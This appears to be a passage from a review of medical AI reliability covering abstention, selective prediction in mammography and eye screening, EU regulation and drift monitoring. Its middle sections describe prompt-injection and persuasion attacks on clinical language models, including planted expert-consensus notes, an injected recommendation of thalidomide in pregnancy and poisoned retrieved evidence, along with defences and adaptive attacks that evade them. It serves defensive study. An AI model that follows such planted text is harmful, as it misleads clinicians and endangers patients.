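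With the basic prompt, the models had to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated, so they were in effect acting as gates. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that they accepted 32% of the false claims overall. They accepted almost 47% of those in discharge notes and 9% of those from social media.

Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models' responses more than whether it is correct. The comparison between sources is weak evidence for this because the claims were different. A common health myth has probably been debunked many times in a model's training data, whereas a physician had newly invented the advice in the discharge note. The models also accepted few of the false claims in the physicians' short cases, even though those were in clinical language too. Changing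 the prompt while keeping the claim the same provides better evidence. Models accepted more false claims when the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed them. When the prompt appealed to popularity instead, acceptance fell to about one in eight.

Larger models accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. One model's measured rate was close to zero only because it refused to answer in the required format.

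### Adding an option to abstain

A model needs some way to decline when it is uncertain about its input. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on medical multiple-choice questions. They made four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key information deleted, and one with both changes. They treated a larger conformal prediction set as a sign of greater uncertainty, with a permitted error rate of 10%.

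Adding the option to abstain raised both uncertainty and abstention much more than deleting key information did. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Turning on the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode made them abstain slightly less often.

The large effect of the abstain option is partly built into the comparison. A model can't choose to abstain on a multiple-choice question that doesn't offer the choice, so the abstention rate starts at zero. The extra option also gives the prediction set one more answer to include, so the set could grow even if the model's uncertainty about the medicine had not increased. But the practical advice to give a system an explicit way to decline is sound.

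Giving the model the option to abstain is far from enough. Human annotators reviewed questions with missing information and judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of them, but the model abstained on only 13.16% of those. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.43% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely abstains unnecessarily.

That conclusion is doubtful. The three percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions, in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. Choosing seven of the 49 at random would also give about five correct abstentions on average. The result shows that the model abstained too rarely, but gives no evidence that it chose when to abstain better than chance.

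### Text planted to change the answer

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that a language model reads, to make the model do something its user did not intend. The text might be in a web page or guideline that the system retrieves, or it might arrive through another company's software.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models in simulated conversations with patients. The models gave an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with injected text, compared with 4 of 108 without it. The team then tried the attack in one scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in October 2025. In 14 of 15 attempts, the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Five attempts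 per model show that the attack could work but are too few to estimate how often it would, and newer models have since replaced these three.

Planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) compared two attacks that tell the model what to answer with six that try to persuade it, for example with a note claiming that specialists agree on a particular treatment. They added each attack to 591 exam questions about patients. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's answer from the right one to the wrong one the attacker had chosen.

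They also tested whether a team of AI agents resists these attacks better than a single model. In MDAgents, a system that assigns harder cases to several agents in different clinical roles, attacks succeeded 60.9% of the time when the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 52.2% for Llama alone. With a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, they succeeded 26.8% of the time against the team and 28.7% against the single model. Every agent reads the same planted text, so an attack can mislead too many of them for the rest to outvote. Most of the Llama agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one-fifth of cases without an attack and almost two-thirds with one.

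The table gives the success rate of attacks on MDAgents with Llama under several defences:

| Defence | Direct instruction | Note claiming expert consensus | All eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 53.4% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 99.2% | 57.4% | 61.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) | 68.6% | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (a classifier that flags injected text) | 0% | 53.4% | 36.3% |
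| PromptArmor (a language model that finds and deletes it) | 2.3% | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Sakib and colleagues' defence | 14.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% |

PromptGuard 2 works as a gate because when it flags a record, the system gives no answer. It stopped every direct instruction in the first column but none of the expert-consensus notes, which is unsurprising because a false specialist opinion contains no instruction to detect. PromptGuard 2 did better than the new defence on direct instructions, so a hospital might want to use both.

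### Checking opinions against findings

Sakib and colleagues' defence relies on a distinction that doctors already make in their notes, between what they observed and what they concluded. It runs after the system has given an initial answer:

1. A small language model labels each sentence in the record as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or an interpretation, such as a diagnosis, recommendation or instruction.
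2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation against the observations and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the system's answer.
4. The software deletes any interpretation that fails, and the system answers again.

In one example, a newborn exposed to HIV needs the drug zidovudine. The record contains a planted note with the claim that experts recommend only reassurance, and the system changes its answer to match. The record also contains a true interpretation, that the mother's detectable viral load puts the baby at high risk. The findings support this interpretation but not the planted note, so the software deletes only the note, and the system recommends zidovudine again.

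The defence works because a model can often identify a bad argument that it has just followed. When the researchers asked models to check the planted text separately, the models rejected it in 84–89% of the cases in which it had misled them. *When Helpfulness Backfires* similarly found that models comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the knowledge to identify the flaw.

Separating observations from interpretations is essential. Without that step, the planted text counted as evidence for its own claims, and the expert-consensus note succeeded in 33–40% of cases, compared with 10% when the step was included.

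Across all the systems tested on exam questions, the defence cut the success rate of attacks from 22–61% to 4–7%. Accuracy without an attack changed by less than one percentage point, and the extra processing cost about $2 per 1,000 records. The defence was less effective on MPIB, a benchmark that plants unsafe advice in retrieved documents and requires a written recommendation. Harmful answers on MPIB fell from 27–34% to 12–20%. PromptArmor did not flag any of the planted advice, and MPIB's own defences changed the share of harmful answers by at most five percentage points.

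The same Qwen model checked the interpretations and rated the harm of the final answers, which could have favoured the defence. But when a different model rated one system's answers, the improvement was similar, with harmful answers falling from 145 to 76 out of 582.

### True opinions that the defence deletes

The defence can also delete a correct opinion if the checking model can't confirm it. To measure this, the researchers added notes that pointed to the right answer. These are the results for exam questions and for the hardest of the other question sets:

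| | Exam questions | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no added note | 89% | 37% |
| With a true note | 98% | 83% |
| With a true note and the defence | 93% | 52% |

On the hardest questions, the defence therefore loses about 31 right answers for every 100 records with a true note. It cuts the success rate of attacks from 36.1% to 5.4%, but attacks can only spoil answers that would have been right, so this saves about 11 right answers for every 100 records with a planted note. By this count, the defence does more harm than good unless planted notes are nearly three times as common as true ones. On the exam questions, it loses five or six right answers and saves about 21, so it helps overall if planted notes are at least a quarter as common as true ones, which would still be an extraordinary rate of attack for a hospital.

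This comparison understates the defence's value, because few real records contain a note that gives the answer to the question the AI is working on, and an error chosen by an attacker may be much more dangerous than an ordinary one. But it still suggests that software should flag doubtful opinions for a clinician instead of deleting them, as with extreme laboratory values, because the specialist who wrote the note may have knowledge that the checking model lacks.

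The defence is also less effective against more capable attackers. Attacks designed to evade one of its steps succeeded in 3–14% of cases, compared with 19–52% without the defence. A program that rewrote its text up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without it. That program had no information about the defence, so an attacker that adapted to it might succeed more often.

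The defence does not cover false observations. If someone changes a potassium result from 4.2 to 6.8, the defence treats the new value as evidence. Detecting the change would require the range and consistency checks described earlier, or a comparison with the laboratory's own copy.

### Poisoned evidence that reads well

Many medical language models retrieve documents before answering, because guidelines change after a model's training ends. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) built a test of what happens when that evidence is misleading. A language model wrote more than 4,400 texts, each designed to support a wrong answer to an exam question. Some were passages of evidence, such as an outdated guideline or a reversed warning about a drug, and others were chains of reasoning that reached a wrong conclusion.

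A medically trained reviewer then rated 196 of the texts and judged 91.3% fully plausible. The figure was 97.3% for the 112 evidence passages, which a gate on retrieved documents would check.

The rating was fairly easy to get because it asked whether a text was coherent enough that a non-expert might treat it as useful, not whether it would convince a doctor. The texts had already passed a vote by three language models that looked for subtle errors, so an attacker's first attempt might be less convincing. The reviewer thought the error was hard to spot in 65.2% of the passages, but in none of the outdated guidelines. Thirteen of the 196 texts actually supported the right answer.

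Even so, the result is a problem for plausibility gates. A gate that checked only whether a passage made medical sense would let nearly all of these through, and a stricter one would start to block genuine passages, because they too are only plausible. The gate has to check something else, such as who published the passage, when, and whether trusted sources agree. For example, a date check could catch many outdated guidelines, even plausible ones.

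Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each passage was trustworthy, and the model caught 92–93% of the poisoned ones. This is much better than a plausibility check, but the test may have been too easy. The genuine passages were abstracts of published research and the poisoned ones were machine-written, so the model could have relied partly on style.

Ignoring all retrieved evidence is not a good solution either. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, on exam questions with poisoned passages and on research questions with genuine abstracts:

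| | Poisoned passages | Genuine abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 86.4% | 48.1% |
| Uses the evidence | 54.7% | 69.7% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 72.2% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 70.5% |

Med-TrustRouter, the team's own method, produces five candidate answers in different ways. It keeps the one based on the question alone unless another seems reliably better or the judge rates the evidence as trustworthy. InstructRAG, an earlier method, has the model write out its reasons for using or discounting what it retrieved. InstructRAG did slightly better on both sets in the table. Med-TrustRouter's main advantage was against poisoned chains of reasoning, where it scored 71.1% on the harder set, compared with 54.6% for InstructRAG. Med-TrustRouter needs almost six model calls per question.

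Software can check the model's output as well as its input. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a filter by Alber and colleagues that compares a model's medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. As with OOD detectors, the share of correct flags would fall if harmful outputs were rarer in practice than in the test. A knowledge graph could show that a drug is wrong for a disease, but not whether a specialist had recommended it for a particular patient.

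### Exam questions and real records

Most of these evaluations are arguably clinically unrealistic. Hospital notes rarely mention medical tests that don't exist, and doctors don't choose from a list of answers. An attacker would also need some way to get text into the record, which Sakib and colleagues did not study. They point out that real records are longer than exam questions and spread across many notes. A planted sentence might have less influence in a long record, but a clinician would also be less likely to notice it.

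Models can score worse on more realistic material. In the Mount Sinai study, they accepted false claims most often in real discharge notes and much less often in short cases written for the study. However, some of the false advice in the discharge notes was fairly harmless, such as avoiding citrus fruit before a blood test, and accepting it is a far less serious mistake than recommending thalidomide in pregnancy.

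In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) similarly criticise tests that count every unsupported statement equally. Two models with the same failure rate can carry very different risks, because a made-up citation wastes a clinician's time while a made-up treatment protocol could injure a patient.

Mahmud Omar, first author of the Mount Sinai study, suggests that hospitals use its dataset to measure how often a system passes on a false claim. Hospitals that do this should also run the system on unaltered notes and count how often it questions true claims, because a model that doubted every recommendation would score perfectly on the first test but be useless on a ward.

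## What happens in the clinic after a system declines to answer

The risk of a wrong diagnosis remains after a rejection and depends on what happens next, which could be a new photograph, a doctor's reading, a referral to another hospital or nothing at all. Staff can do nothing by accident if they don't know that the system declined to answer. Nurses who used COMPOSER, for example, probably couldn't tell an "indeterminate" hour from a low-risk one.

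Suppose a hospital sends 500 cases a day to an AI system with 85% coverage, so the system declines to answer 75 and a person has to review them. At five minutes each, one doctor can review all 75 in six and a quarter hours. If coverage falls to 75%, the doctor has 125 cases and can finish only 96 in an eight-hour day, so the queue grows by 29 cases every day. Some of the waiting patients may be urgent, and the hospital has no AI answer to help identify them.

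Rejected cases also tend to take longer than average. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that looks for animals in wildlife photographs and passes the hardest 1% to people. They estimate that it cuts human work from 302 hours a month to about 3. But the 302 hours assumes ten seconds for every photograph, and easy ones take one second by the paper's own estimate. If only the hardest 1% take ten seconds, people could check all the photographs in about 33 hours, and the hardest 1% would make up more than 8% of that work.

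The system's thresholds maximise accuracy within a limit on the share of cases passed to people. A short-staffed hospital could set its thresholds the same way. The limit would protect doctors from overload, but the system would answer some cases that a cost-based threshold would reject.

### Eye clinics in Thailand

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used AI to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work.

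A strict image-quality gate can lead to unnecessary hospital visits and missed disease. Suppose a clinic photographs 100 people a day, 10% of them have disease that needs treatment, and the gate rejects 20 people for reasons unrelated to disease. If the clinic refers all 20 to an eye hospital, on average 18 of them would travel there without needing treatment. If nurses first retake the photographs and half of the new ones pass, that number falls to nine. Some people won't make the journey, which is dangerous because on average two of the 20 have disease that the AI never assessed.

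In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists read every image as an added safeguard. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% got a referral. That figure combines patients with eye disease, those with poor eyesight and those whose images the system could not grade, so it doesn't show how many referrals resulted from rejected images.

### Letting AI settle only the confident mammograms

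Breast screening has the largest body of evidence on dividing cases between AI and doctors. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called decision referral. The AI gives each mammogram a suspicion score, then classifies it as normal if the score is below a lower threshold and as suspicious if it is above an upper one. A radiologist reads the mammograms that score in between.

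The team simulated this with past mammograms from the German screening programme. These are the results for two screening sites that had supplied no training data:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist overall, but it improved the combined result because it was better on the cases where its confidence was high. Its AUROC was 95.1% on all the mammograms and 98.2% on those it classified without referral. It correctly classified 63% of examinations as normal, and radiologists would not have needed to read these.

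The simulation favoured the AI in some ways. It assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI answer. The test data also left out cancers that both of the original radiologists had missed, and the comparison was with one radiologist, whereas the German programme uses two. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study.

### Decision referral in German screening

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested a cautious version of this method in a study called PRAIM. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and the AI supported them in two ways:

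- **Normal tag.** The AI marked the least suspicious examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist.
- **Safety net.** If a radiologist judged an examination normal and the AI found it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. The radiologist could then change the reading or keep it.

For the remaining examinations, about 39% of those in the AI group, the software displayed no prediction.

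The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist had used the AI software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the group without AI, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

The safety net may account for much of the extra detection:

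| In the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI found the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 |
| Woman called back for tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the total difference of one per 1,000. The second radiologist might have caught some of them without the alert, though. Radiologists dismissed more than half of the alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to find out how many of the women whose alerts were dismissed had cancer.

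These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had the higher callback rate, 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. Eisemann and colleagues ran many checks that support their method, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never cause harm.

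The AI software at first could not enlarge all four views together, and its annotations did not display properly in other software when radiologists met to discuss a case. Some radiologists therefore stopped using it for examinations without a normal tag. These included every examination that could trigger the safety net, so the lack of a zoom function could prevent the safety net from working.

### Leaving some mammograms unread

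Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the callback rate 15.0% lower. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read.

Leaving the tagged examinations unread would have saved only about 46% of the reading time, although they made up 59% of all examinations. Radiologists in the AI group already read them faster, spending an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on any other examination. They would also have missed the 20 cancers they found in the tagged examinations, or about one per 7,700 tagged examinations.

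MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. In the full results, published in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it.

A 2026 study of Google's mammography AI in Britain's National Health Service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, shows why a hospital should first run a system without letting it affect care. The team ran the AI this way on 9,266 cases at 12 sites and had to recalibrate its thresholds because the new data differed so much from the earlier data. If the AI had been making decisions, the wrong thresholds could have changed how many cases were left to radiologists and how many cancers were missed.

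### Should doctors see an uncertain guess?

When a system passes a case to a doctor, it can also display the answer it would have given. Bondi and colleagues tested whether this helps. They recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had been too uncertain to settle any of these photographs, and the team chose them so that its best guess was right half the time. The message beside each photograph varied:

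| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| AI deferred | 61.9% |
| AI's guess | about 56% |
| AI deferred, and its guess | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from the averages in the paper.)

People did best when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its guess. Bondi and colleagues suggest that these people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. Seeing only the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects held generally, showing the AI's guesses would improve overall accuracy only if more than 63% of them were right. In the full test set, the AI was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred.

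This is weak evidence about doctors because the participants were not clinicians, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact pattern would hold for other tasks or for experts. When two wildlife experts took the same test, knowing that the AI had deferred helped both, but the other effects differed. Bondi and colleagues also cite related evidence from medicine, an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians' diagnoses became less accurate after they saw wrong advice. PRAIM's safety net reduces this risk by having radiologists judge the mammogram before they see the AI's assessment.

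The experiment also suggests that the same cases are difficult for people and AI. Without seeing the AI's guess, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. Hospitals should therefore not assume that doctors will be as accurate on rejected cases as on ordinary ones. In the earlier example, with 75 rejections a day, a doctor who is wrong on 4% of all cases but 20% of rejected ones would make 15 errors a day on the rejections, rather than the three implied by the overall rate.

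### Can a missing warning create false trust?

If an AI system flags doubtful cases, doctors may relax when they see no flag. PRAIM allows an indirect check, because the AI assessed every mammogram, including those in the group without AI support. Among examinations the AI classed as normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group. This could mean the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful.

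However, the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers), and chance or differences between the groups could explain the gap. Radiologists in the AI group also called back slightly more of the women whose examinations the AI classed as normal, 1.2% compared with 1.1%. They would have called back fewer if they had trusted the tag blindly.

PRAIM's design could create false trust in another way. When a radiologist judges an untagged examination normal and no alert follows, the AI was usually unsure, but the radiologist could take the missing alert as agreement. Displaying "AI unsure" would remove the ambiguity, and the wildlife experiment suggests that it might also make people more careful.

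### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices. Several of them bear on rejection:

- **Accuracy.** The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it.
- **Faulty data.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this.
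- **Manipulation.** The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial inputs and tampering with training data.
- **Consistency.** The system must perform consistently throughout its life.

Article 15 doesn't require a plausibility gate or a confidence threshold, and it doesn't mention coverage, the share of cases a device answers. A maker could state that a device is 95% accurate without saying that this applies only to the 60% of cases it answers. It's also unclear how the rule on outsiders applies to a clinic that alters its own scans, since the clinic is an authorised user.

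These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028. A device already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Makers also lack most of the technical standards on how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

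The rules could change again before 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, considers it settled that AI medical devices fall under the high-risk rules. But Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal that would exempt them by default. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on the wider reform of medical-device law that includes this proposal, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

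The US FDA sets conditions called special controls for some types of device. For software that diagnoses eye disease from retinal photographs, these controls require labelling that explains how to take good images and warns about factors that affect image quality.

### Watching the rejection rate

A hospital can monitor its rejection rate every day without knowing any correct diagnoses. A sudden change in the rate can reveal drift, which is a shift in the incoming data or the system's behaviour.

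In the earlier example, the system normally rejects 75 of 500 cases a day. If cases are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 8$$

The hospital could investigate whenever the daily number of rejections is more than three standard deviations from normal, which means below 52 or above 98. If a software update raised the true rejection rate to 20%, the number would exceed the upper limit on more than half of days. A rise to 17% would add only ten rejections a day and could go unnoticed for weeks, so the hospital should also check weekly or monthly totals.

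A serious problem with one scanner may not be noticeable in the hospital's total. Suppose the 500 cases come equally from ten scanners, and a fault raises one scanner's rejection rate from 15% to 40%. Its daily rejections rise from about 7 or 8 to 20, but the hospital's total rises only to about 88, which is within the limits. A separate chart for each scanner would reveal the fault, because 20 is almost five standard deviations above that scanner's average. Recording the reason for each rejection would also help staff find the cause, since a rise in blurred images suggests a problem with the equipment or staff, while a rise in unfamiliar but sharp images suggests a new group of patients or a new disease.

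A fall in the rejection rate can be as worrying as a rise. It could mean that images have improved, but also that an update has switched off the gate or that the model has become overconfident.

In PRAIM, the developers set the AI's thresholds to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the AI tagged 56.7% as normal and triggered the safety net for 1.5%. The women screened may have differed from those in the earlier data, and the company updated the AI models three times during the study, so the gap of about three percentage points in normal tags doesn't show that the AI had become less accurate.

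A steady rejection rate doesn't prove that a system is safe. If a disease becomes less common, a model can start to overstate every patient's risk while its rejection rate hardly changes. To detect this, the hospital has to check some of the cases the system accepted. Suppose doctors review 20 randomly chosen accepted cases a day and the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The expected number of errors rises from one a day to two, which is hard to notice on any single day. Over 20 working days, it rises from 20 to 40, a difference that is very unlikely to arise by chance.
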